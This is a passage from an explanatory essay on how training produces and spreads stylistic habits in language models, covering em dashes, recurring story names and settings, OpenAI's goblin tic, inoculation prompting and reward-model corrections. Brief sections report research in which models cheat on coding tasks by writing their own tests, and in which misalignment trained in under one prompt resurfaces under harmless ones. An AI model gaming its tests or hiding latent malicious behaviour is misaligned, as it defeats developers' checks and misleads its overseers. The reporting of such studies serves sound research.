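The human baselines differ too. The Pile has about 0.4 em dashes per thousand tokens, far fewer than Freeburg's published essays. The two studies also disagree about GPT-4o-mini. Mahapatra's figures imply that it wrote about 0.5 em dashes per thousand tokens, while Freeburg counted 4.16 per thousand words. The difference between tokens and words is much too small to explain this, so the prompts or the counting programs must have a large effect.

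Text processing can also remove em dashes from a corpus before anyone counts them. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, first searched PubMed and found none, because the database replaces such characters with simpler ones in nearly all abstracts. On medRxiv, a medical preprint server that keeps them, the share of papers with at least one em dash in the Discussion section rose from 4.2% before ChatGPT's release to 11.6% afterward, and reached 20.3% in 2025. Text from recent years is therefore a doubtful baseline for how often people use em dashes.

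Freeburg discusses another explanation, by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who suggests that models learned the em dash from digitised books of the 19th century, when its use peaked. This and the markdown theory could both be true, since both concern the pretraining text. To test them separately, researchers could pretrain one small model without old books and another without markdown, then compare how often each uses em dashes. Neither theory explains why rates differ so much between models that were presumably all trained on both old books and markdown.

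Another possible explanation is that raters reward prose that sounds educated. Freeburg objects that this would not explain why em dashes survive an instruction to avoid formatting while semicolons and other marks of educated prose do not. However, Freeburg reports no counts for semicolons or those other marks. Raters' taste for em dashes would be easy to test, because replacing one with a comma or a full stop changes almost nothing else in a sentence.

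### The lighthouse keeper

The evidence is more complete for stories, because one of the models studied has public training data. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story with five slightly different prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter Think version of Olmo 3.

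Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words: the names Elias, Mara and Elara, the word "lighthouse", and seven occupations, including keeper, clockmaker and librarian. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and Elias in 26.5%. Claude gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Hamilton and Mimno then looked for these words in 2,700 contemporary novels and in Olmo 3's training data, where they used a classifier to pick out fiction. The table gives rates per million words.

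| Word | All four models | Olmo 3 | Novels | Olmo 3 pretraining fiction | Olmo 3 post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 893 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 85 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 6,626 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 714 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 1,959 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The researchers mostly compare the average for all four models with Olmo 3's data. Comparing Olmo 3 with its own data is fairer, and it shrinks the gap for some words. The four models together used "Mara" 240 times as often as the post-training stories, but nearly all of that came from GPT-5.4-Mini. Olmo 3 used the name only four times as often as the stories did. It still used "Elara" about 60 times as often, and "lighthouse" about 190 times.

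Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, about 4%, contained any of the eleven words. Many of the others were fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and cartoons. This is the strongest evidence against the view that a model favours whatever its data contains most of, because Olmo 3 would then write fan fiction.

### How rare stories could come to dominate

The case is weaker against the more careful claim that a model matches frequencies in context. A request with no details is a different context from a request for fan fiction, where the user names the characters and the model writes about them. Suppose that 2,000 of the post-training stories answered a bare request such as "Write a story", and that 1,500 of those contained one of the eleven words. The words would then appear in 75% of the stories in that context, but those stories would be only 1.9% of the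 total. Hamilton and Mimno don't report how many stories answered bare requests, but they note that lighthouse stories are concentrated among generic fiction, which fits this explanation.

Rewards could also have made the words more common. To go from 3.8% to 88.3%, the odds have to grow about 190-fold. At β = 0.1, an advantage of about 0.5 in reward would be enough at the optimum. The researchers found that the share of stories with one of the eleven words rises from stage to stage in the data:

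| Stage | Stories | With one of the eleven words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The rise in the later stages may have more to do with where the stories came from than with the stages themselves. Three-quarters of all the stories came from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and only 2.6% of those contained one of the words. At least 49,000 of the WildChat stories must be in the SFT data, because the later stages have too few stories to include them all. The later data draw more heavily on other sources.

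For DPO, the share among preferred answers means little without the share among rejected ones. If 8% of the rejected stories also had a lighthouse or an Elias, DPO would do little to make these details more likely. The researchers counted only the preferred answers, though the rejected ones are also public. In reinforcement learning, the score each rollout receives matters more than the text in the data set.

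The most direct check would be to ask each released version of Olmo 3 for 1,000 stories and see when Elara appears. Hamilton and Mimno tested only the finished model. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think version lost most of its variety in meaning during SFT, which suggests that SFT would account for much of the change.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) found the same for a simpler task. When asked to "Pick a word", 105 models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. In three model families with public intermediate versions, SFT moved the answers to 96 such requests toward the consensus more than any other stage did, and later stages changed them little.

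Word frequency didn't explain the most popular answers there either. "Serendipity" ranked only 113th in general frequency among the 122 different answers, and the most popular answer was also the most frequent word in only 14 of the 96 categories. But general frequency is a poor guide to how people would answer, because people asked to pick a word rarely pick "the". In 18 of 20 categories with human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's, so the models weren't simply copying human choices.

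**Names from other models.** The name "Elara" is very rare in human fiction. It has a rate of 0.0 per million words in the novels and appears in only three of 272,600 human stories from a Reddit writing forum. In Olmo 3's post-training stories, the rate is 108 per million. The name almost certainly came from other language models, whose answers make up much of the post-training data. Olmo 3 may therefore have learned the habit from those models, in which case the original cause lies in the training of an earlier model.

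*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found similar favourite names in 20 models, which wrote stories in four languages around a set of five pictures or words. A model's most common name typically belonged to more than a fifth of its characters. Most of these names are not popular in real life. Even in French, where Leo was the most common name in both the stories and the birth register, 16.6% of the characters had that name, compared with only 0.7% of the babies.

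When the researchers gave each model a list of its 20 favourite names to avoid, new favourites such as Hemlock and Fitzwilliam replaced them. The training data may explain why Olmo 3 prefers Elara, but the tendency to settle on a few names seems to be a separate problem that doesn't depend on any particular name.

### Does training select the safest stories?

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that post-training steers models away from adult content and other companies' characters, leaving the harmless lighthouse stories. They did not test this, but their counts allow a rough check. Suppose training only removed unsafe stories and left the proportions of the rest unchanged. The 3,053 stories with one of the eleven words would make up 88.3% of what remained only if about 400 others were left, so training would have had to remove 99.5% of the stories without the words. Many of those may be unsuitable,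 but it is hard to believe that nearly all are.

The sources of the stories don't clearly support the idea either. A data set about safety had the highest share of stories with one of the words, as expected if the idea is right, but this was only 23 of 101 stories (22.8%). The share was nearly as high, at 20.4% of 1,650 stories, in a data set for teaching models to follow several instructions at once, which has no obvious connection with safety.

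Other research does show that post-training makes fiction calmer. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the openings of human stories to four versions of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and classified the emotion in each sentence of the continuations. The table shows the results for stories from *The New Yorker*.

| | Human | Base | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences expressing conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
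| Sentences expressing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model's stories were more dramatic than the human ones, and training made them less dramatic than the human ones. Variation in style also fell. The base model's stories varied six times as much in style as the human ones, compared with 0.84 times as much after SFT and about half as much after DPO. The prompt may explain part of the drop at SFT, because the base model continued a text while the tuned versions received an instruction in a chat template.

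A preference for safe stories could produce this pattern, but so could raters who like conventional writing, typicality bias, or example answers in a businesslike tone. Li and colleagues say their measurements show where the change occurs but not why. A preference for safe stories also doesn't explain why models choose a lighthouse, since a bakery or a school play is just as safe. Something else must determine which harmless setting they use.

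Researchers could test the suggestion by comparing how DPO changes the probability of three kinds of story: one set in a lighthouse, an equally innocent one set elsewhere, and one with adult content. If safety is the reason, the probability of both innocent stories should rise by about the same amount. If the probability of the lighthouse story rises more, the data must favour it for another reason.

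*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* shows only that the words are more common in the post-training stories than in novels or pretraining fiction, although later papers have described it as tracing the habit to its source. Nobody has retrained the model without the suspected stories. Researchers could do this, because Olmo 3's data are public and Hamilton and Mimno have released the identifiers of the 3,053 documents. They would post-train one copy of the model without those documents and another without 3,053 other stories. They should count how often each copy repeats any name or setting, not just Elias and the lighthouse, because the first copy might repeat a different one instead.

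## How a rewarded style spreads to other contexts

In April 2026, OpenAI published an investigation into why its models had begun putting goblins into their metaphors. The company had rewarded the habit only while training one optional ChatGPT personality, but goblins also appeared in conversations with users who had not chosen that personality.

### Why a style crosses from one prompt to another

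A model uses the same weights for every prompt. When developers reward a style under one prompt, the model can learn to use it only with that prompt or everywhere. Both earn the same reward, because the reward doesn't penalise the style under other prompts. A KL penalty doesn't prevent the spread either if developers calculate it only on answers to the training prompts.

A simplified model shows how the change can divide. Suppose that

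log-odds of the style = a + b × (1 with the prompt, 0 without it)

The term a affects every prompt, and b affects only one. If all the training uses that prompt, the reward depends on the sum a + b, and ordinary training steps raise the two terms equally. When the sum rises by 2, each term rises by 1, so the odds of the style grow by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, with the prompt and exp(1), about 2.7, without it. In a real network, the share of the change that affects all prompts could be much smaller or larger than half.

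### The goblins in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar after it launched in November 2025. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, including the words "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across a few of them. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

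With GPT-5.4 the words became more common again, and by a larger amount. This time OpenAI found them concentrated among users who had selected the "Nerdy" personality. Its system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the conversation, began "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human." It also told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per Nerdy response, divided by the number per other response, was therefore

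(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

Some of this gap probably comes from the prompt, which asks for playful language. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games.

OpenAI looked for a cause in training by having Codex, its coding agent, compare answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. For each task, Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers containing neither. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher. An unbiased reward would do so in about half.

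OpenAI doesn't give the size of the difference in score, so we can't use the odds formula to estimate how much the habit should have grown. The answers also differed in other ways, so the reward may have favoured playful writing in general, and playful answers may have contained more goblins. Reinforcement learning would make goblins more common whether the reward favoured them directly or favoured playful writing that contained more of them.

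OpenAI then tracked the two words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. Their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. In the simplified model, this happens when almost all of the change is in the term *a*, which affects every prompt.

Goblins can be concentrated in Nerdy answers even if their rate rises by the same factor with and without the Nerdy prompt. Suppose training raised the rate from 0.5% to 2% of answers with the prompt, and the rate without it was always 78 times lower. The rate without the prompt would then rise from about 0.006% to 0.026%, which is also a fourfold increase. Few users would notice, but there were 39 times as many answers without the prompt, so they would contain a third of all the goblins.

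### The feedback loop

GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, it found many examples containing those words. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

OpenAI describes a loop that could carry a habit from one round of training to the next:

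1. The reward for a playful style raises the probability of answers that happen to mention creatures.
2. The model writes more rollouts with creatures in them.
3. Developers reuse some of these rollouts as example answers for SFT.
4. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to mention creatures, so the next round of reinforcement learning starts from a higher probability.

The odds formula shows why step 4 matters. If the reward triples the odds of a habit in every round, the odds at the end of a round depend on the odds at the start. The KL penalty doesn't pull the model back to its original rate, because each round's penalty is relative to a new reference model that already has more of the habit.

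Suppose a habit starts at 0.1% of answers, SFT teaches the model the habit at the same rate as in the SFT examples, and the examples that are not reused rollouts stay at 0.1%. The table shows the rate after each round of reinforcement learning.

| Reused rollouts, as a share of the SFT examples | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.30% |
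| 20% | 0.30% | 0.42% | 0.49% | 0.53% |
| 50% | 0.30% | 0.60% | 1.04% | 1.69% |
| 100% | 0.30% | 0.89% | 2.63% | 7.50% |

When the reused share is 20%, the habit's rate levels off at about 0.6%. While a habit is rare, it keeps growing from round to round only if the multiplier times the reused share is greater than 1. A modest reward can therefore make a habit very common if developers reuse enough of the model's own writing.

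OpenAI measured the higher scores for creature words, the rise in mentions during training, and the presence of the words in GPT-5.5's SFT data, but it inferred the connections between these parts of the loop. It doesn't report how many SFT examples contained the words, what share of those examples came from rewarded rollouts, or what happened when it trained a model without them. It also doesn't describe a run without the Nerdy reward, so something else in the same training could have raised the rates of creature words both with and without the prompt.

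The increase in GPT-5.5 is consistent with the loop but doesn't prove it. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 started training before anyone had found the cause, so its training may have included the Nerdy reward as well as the reused answers.

### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Nerdy answers had contained two-thirds of those mentions, so the retirement alone could have removed up to that share. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training examples that contained them.

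Both changes to training are useful because old rollouts can sustain a habit after the reward is removed. In the example with 50% reused rollouts, a habit at 1.69% would still be at 0.90% after one round without the reward and 0.50% after two. Filtering the rollouts would reduce it immediately.

These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the instruction had already become public on GitHub and appeared twice in the prompt. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so it works only where OpenAI includes it. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without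 it, for users who like the goblins.

### A similar account from Anthropic

In September 2026 Jackson Kernion, an engineer who works on fine-tuning Claude at Anthropic, gave a comparable explanation for a decline in Claude's writing. According to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), Kernion said that the models after Opus 4.6 were trained heavily on writing technical explanations for other AI models. Some rewards favoured explanations that a model could understand, and a model can follow much denser text than a person can. Claude then wrote just as densely for people.

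Kernion's remedy was to reward concise explanations that people find easy to read more heavily, and Kernion thought Opus 5.5 had struck a better balance. This is a second case of a style spreading beyond the setting where developers rewarded it, but the report contains no measurements. Kernion also said that developers had concentrated on mathematics and code, which could have hurt the writing in other ways.

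### Controlled tests with goblins

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026; not the group that wrote *Echo Chamber*) tested the spread directly in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They generated answers to ordinary requests, kept those that mentioned a goblin, and fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on them, always with the same system prompt. They then counted mentions of goblins under that prompt and under others.

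When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit of mentioning goblins spread widely to other prompts. The Qwen model mentioned them in 56.0% of answers with the training prompt and 39.4% with other prompts. For the Llama model, the rates were 60.1% and 50.5%. When the training prompt was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed almost entirely with that prompt, where goblin mentions were 61.9 percentage points more common than with other prompts.

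The researchers attribute the difference to how close a prompt is to the model's default character. Before fine-tuning, they measured closeness by comparing the model's internal activations under each prompt with those under no system prompt. Across 15 training prompts and four behaviours, habits learned under more distant prompts spread less, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

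If this result carried over to ChatGPT, the mentions of goblins should have been confined to the Nerdy personality. But earlier training can change the outcome. Zhao and colleagues also trained models in two stages, first on goblin answers with no system prompt and then on goblin answers with a specific system prompt. The table averages the results over three such prompts.

| Goblin training | Mentions with the specific prompt | Mentions with other prompts |
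|---|---|---|
| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

After the first stage, training with the specific prompt raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. The loop that OpenAI describes could create similar conditions. Once SFT has taught a model to mention goblins across prompts, a later reward under the Nerdy prompt may strengthen that general habit.

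The two sets of results may also conflict less than they appear to, because OpenAI reported relative changes. An untrained model rarely mentions goblins. If its rate were 0.01%, the 0.4% in the table would be a fortyfold increase, although the increase under the training prompt would still be far larger. The experiment also used SFT, with a goblin in every example, while OpenAI's reward acted on a word the model used only occasionally.

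Zhao and colleagues then trained the models with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and added a penalty for changing their answers when they had no system prompt. The rate of goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% for Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% for Llama, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. This supports the view that the habit had spread because nothing in training discouraged it under other prompts.

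### Inoculation prompting

Prompting for a trait during training can also make a model show that trait less when the prompt is absent. Two groups published this method, called inoculation prompting, in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to school mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals in its answers to unrelated requests.

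The researchers then repeated the training with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" and removed the prompt for testing. The model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the training prompt was an instruction to capitalise instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The researchers also repeated the experiment with a Qwen model and a short test prompt asking for concise answers. Inoculating against Spanish gave English in capitals 75% of the time, a combination absent from the training data. Inoculating against capitals gave Spanish with ordinary capitalisation 96% of the time.

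Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. In SFT, the push on a token is 1 − q, where q is the probability the model currently gives that token. Without an instruction, a model might begin an answer in Spanish 1% of the time, so a Spanish example pushes that probability up with a strength of 0.99. If the instruction has raised the probability to 95%, the push is only 0.05.

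Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers first taught a model to answer in German as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob", then fine-tuned it on more German answers. When the second stage used the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to answer in German as Bob too. When it used "You are Alice", the model kept answering in Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, "You are Alice" did not prevent the spread, so the prompt worked only after the model had learned to associate it with German.

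In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts that bring out a trait more strongly before training also inoculate better. In four tests, the correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In one test, which used rude but persuasive replies from Reddit, a request for a "very mean and disrespectful response" reduced rudeness more than a request for a "harassing" one. The method can be sensitive to wording. Changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made one prompt much less effective.

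Inoculation can also leave the trait in place for other prompts to bring out. Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training on insecure code, to stop the model from becoming malicious in general. The model then behaved well by default but sometimes gave malicious answers when told "You write secure code". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also found such behaviour under harmless system prompts.

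Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced this leakage by adding examples that lacked the unwanted trait and were paired with many prompts. These clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training. Leakage fell in all six tests, including tests of poetic style and capital letters.

### Why the Nerdy prompt did not inoculate

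The Nerdy prompt didn't work as an inoculation, even though OpenAI applied the reward only with that prompt, possibly because it called for playful language and never mentioned goblins. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt about loving birds failed to inoculate a model against a preference for owls, while even a prompt about hating owls succeeded.

But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because the first sentence of the same prompt was enough to keep the goblins from spreading in Zhao and colleagues' SFT experiment. Reinforcement learning may matter more. In SFT, a prompt that makes a trait more likely weakens training's push toward it. In reinforcement learning, the initial push is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the trait, so a prompt that raises p from 1% to 20% makes the push 16 times stronger. The push would become small again only if the prompt brought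 out goblins in nearly every answer.

Zhao and colleagues also tried inoculation in reinforcement learning, on programming tasks where the model could cheat by writing its own test. Instructing the model to cheat during training reduced its later cheating from 41.8% to 23.3% when it had no system prompt, but the result varied greatly between runs. With the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", cheating fell only from 54.7% to 45.1%. These results suggest that inoculation is less reliable with rewards than with example answers, although the experiment measured cheating rather than style.

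Reusing rollouts could also have undone any inoculation. If developers copy a Nerdy answer into SFT data without its system prompt, the model learns to write that way for everyone. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompts.

### Is it enough to filter out the words?

Removing every example with a goblin stops the model from copying the word directly, but research on subliminal learning suggests that text can pass on a preference without mentioning it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect with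 owls in GPT-4.1, which named the owl about 10% of the time before training on the numbers and 25% afterward.

However, the effect seems fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the model's weights, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student trained and tested with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. With no system prompt, the figure was only 12.9%, compared with 8.9% before training. Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely explanation for goblins that spread across prompts.

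Banning words while a model writes has different effects from filtering its finished answers, because the model has to write something else. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, told a model to love snails and asked it for numbers. When they banned digits, it wrote "snail". When they banned that word, it wrote fragments such as "snai", and when they banned the first three letters, it wrote "snill" and "snoo". In models that had learned a favourite animal through fine-tuning, banning the first fragment of its name prevented these substitutions. These models are closer to the goblin case, since GPT-5.5's habit also came from training.

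Even an incomplete ban can reduce what a student model learns. The widest ban Kim and Choi tested cut the transfer of a preference to about a quarter of its original level, although the teachers' outputs still differed 81% as much as before. For goblins, a simpler risk is that a filter's word list is incomplete. A filter for only "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed the raccoons and pigeons.

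Filtering text also doesn't correct a biased reward. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge's scores could pass a hidden preference to a model. The researchers split the reward into a part that two judges shared and a part on which they differed. The second part made up a few per cent of the reward's variance, and removing it stopped the transfer, while the model's writing changed as much as before. OpenAI removed the Nerdy reward and filtered the data, but its account doesn't include a goblin rate for a model trained entirely after both changes.

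## Ways to change which style a model favours

Taking logarithms turns the odds formula for training with a KL penalty into a sum:

ln(new odds) = ln(old odds) + Δ / β

A remedy can change the old odds of a style, its reward advantage Δ, or the rule that combines the two. Users can also change how they sample answers from a finished model.

In the earlier example, a style that started at 20% and scored 0.3 higher than the alternative rose to 83% at β = 0.1. Halving its starting odds lowers the final share only to 72%, while halving its reward advantage lowers it to 53%. If the advantage stays at 0.3, the style has to start at about 1.2% to finish at 20%. Changing only the training text is therefore a weak way to reduce a strongly rewarded style.

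### Changing the prior probability

**Filtering and rebalancing.** Developers can delete text in an unwanted style or add text in other styles. A model learns how often a style appears in each context, so they have to change the text that resembles users' requests. In the invented corpus from earlier, 60% of explanations had headers. Reducing that to 30% by deletion would remove 71% of the explanations with headers, or 43% of all explanations, along with the facts in them. A language model could instead rewrite these explanations without headers, but it might add stylistic habits of its own.

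Rebalancing is cheaper in SFT, where the data sets are much smaller. When the developers of Olmo 3 fine-tuned its Think model on broader examples, the new model regained a median of 40% of the lost variety in meaning, according to Karouzos and colleagues. Skobelev and colleagues, whose models approached the variety of human survey answers after a few thousand examples, also prove a limit on the remaining error:

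|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

In this formula, p is the distribution of answers in the target population, q is the model's distribution, and C is the collision probability, the chance that two answers match. If the KL divergence is 0.01, the collision probabilities of p and q differ by at most 0.1. This limit is useful for short answers, but for long texts the divergence can easily exceed 1, and then the formula no longer limits the difference. The formula also only compares the model with its target, so a model that closely fits examples with little variety will write with little variety too.

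*From Lists to Emojis* found that filtering preference data didn't stop formatting from spreading. OpenAI filtered its data and also removed the reward that favoured mentions of goblins.

**Labelling the training text.** Example answers teach a model how to respond, but also what to write about. If most of the example stories feature a kind girl in a cottage, the model learns to follow the request and to write about kind girls in cottages. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separated the two with short tags:

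1. Before pretraining, a language model tags each chunk of text with its topic, setting, people and similar properties. The new model learns to predict the tags and then the text that follows them.
2. In SFT, each example answer also has tags, but the loss skips them. The model learns to write a good answer for given tags, while its choice of tags stays close to what it learned in pretraining.
3. When a user makes a request, the model writes tags first and then an answer to match.

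Springer and colleagues pretrained small models this way and asked them for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story's main character, location, genre and five other attributes. The table shows the average entropy of these labels, which is higher when the stories vary more.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | SFT with tags | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
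| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

Average scores on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within 1.4 points of those after ordinary SFT. The main drawback is that the method has to start in pretraining. When the researchers added tags only during SFT, the 1-billion-parameter model reached 7.06, well short of 7.67. Developers also have to pay for a language model to tag the corpus, and the finished model has to write tags before every answer. When the largest model answered without writing tags first, its score fell to 7.01, about the same as with ordinary SFT.

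The tags described content, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about style. A model trained this way should set its stories in more places than just a lighthouse, but it could still tell them all in the same tone. Springer and colleagues recommend tagging any feature that developers want to vary and the prompt doesn't specify, which could include layout or tone. But with layout tags, the model would use each layout as often as it appears in the pretraining text, so if most explanations there have headers, most of the model's would too.

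**Entropy regularization.** Mahapatra tried to prevent overused styles by changing the pretraining loss:

loss = cross-entropy − λ × entropy of the model's predictions

The second term rewards the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. In the earlier example of a header that follows a passage 70% of the time, the best prediction falls from 70% to 68% at λ = 0.1, 60% at λ = 1 and 53% at λ = 5. With a real vocabulary, the term also raises the probability of thousands of tokens that make no sense in context.

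Mahapatra trained four versions of Pythia 410M from scratch. The table shows the average amplification ratio across the 24 features, where 1 matches the corpus. It also shows the proportion of four-word sequences that are distinct, which measures variety. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy. A perplexity of 48 means the model is as uncertain about real text as if it were choosing among 48 equally likely tokens.

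| λ | Amplification ratio | Perplexity | Distinct sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48.4 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 53.6 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239.3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 786.5 | 0.80 |

Mahapatra considers λ = 5 the best setting and argues that its high perplexity reflects greater variety rather than worse writing. That is hard to accept, because the typical probability the model gives to the actual next word in real text has fallen to about a sixteenth of what it was. Having few repeated sequences doesn't show that the writing is good either, since random strings of words would also have few. Mahapatra leaves tests with human readers to future work.

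The weakest setting, λ = 0.1, looks much more practical because it comes closest to the corpus rates and barely raises perplexity. But the unregularized model already used the features less than the corpus did on average, so the experiment had no general overuse to correct. An average near 1 can also result from too many headers offsetting too few semicolons. The experiment used only one small model per setting, so the changes from 0.96 to 2.16 to 0.78 could partly be chance.

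### Changing the reward

**Counterfactual training pairs.** If a reward model has learned a shortcut, developers can train it on examples in which the shortcut fails. Bharadwaj and colleagues took preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. The answer with the feature therefore stayed the rejected one in every new pair. They mixed in ordinary pairs from Arena so that the new examples wouldn't distort the reward model's other judgements.

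After this training, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. Their average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The disagreement rates are averages across the five features, and the results for individual features differed widely.

| Feature | Change in disagreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
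| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues say that the new pairs overcorrected for flattery and structure, which the reward models had not favoured more than people did. The design of the pairs makes this likely, because each feature appears only in rejected answers. A reward model can therefore keep improving its fit by lowering its scores for lists, even after it favours them less than people do.

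A more balanced method would be to ask people to choose between answers that differ only in the feature, and train on their choices. That would cost more, because people would have to label the new pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected reward models, so their results don't show how much the corrections would change a model's writing.

**Length control and other corrections at scoring time.** Developers can also adjust a reward model's scores without retraining it. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared three ways to do this:

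- A length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the score for every character, so an answer with 1,000 extra characters has to score a full point higher to break even.
- Length regression estimates how much the score usually rises with length and subtracts that amount.
- Their own method edits the reward model's neurons. Using 500 examples, they found the neurons whose activity most closely followed length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or the overlap in wording between prompt and answer. They then fixed each of these neurons, less than 2% of the total, at its median value.

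The table shows results for one reward model, FsfairX. The first two columns give its accuracy when the better answer is more stylish and when it is plainer. For the other columns, the researchers used the reward model to label answers, trained Llama 3 8B on the labels with DPO, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained model's answers with its own.

| Correction | Better answer more stylish | Better answer plainer | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average characters |
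|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 49.7% | 37.8% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 46.9% | 44.0% | 1,881 |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 47.1% | 43.1% | 1,929 |
| Neuron editing | 89.0% | 49.0% | 51.2% | 39.5% | 2,345 |

Both length corrections helped the reward model recognise good plain answers, but made it worse at recognising good stylish ones. Shinoda and colleagues present neuron editing as a way to avoid this trade-off. With FsfairX, neuron editing seems to avoid the trade-off mainly by changing very little. FsfairX's accuracy on good plain answers fell slightly, though a smaller reward model's rose from 45.7% to 47.6%.

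Neuron editing did raise both win rates, so it may have improved the labels in some other way. But the simple penalty works much better for a developer who wants shorter answers. Llama's answers averaged 1,968 characters before DPO, and only the two length corrections kept them from growing longer. This lowered the unadjusted win rate by about three points, though some of that drop may reflect the judge's bias toward long answers.

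### Changing how reward and prior combine

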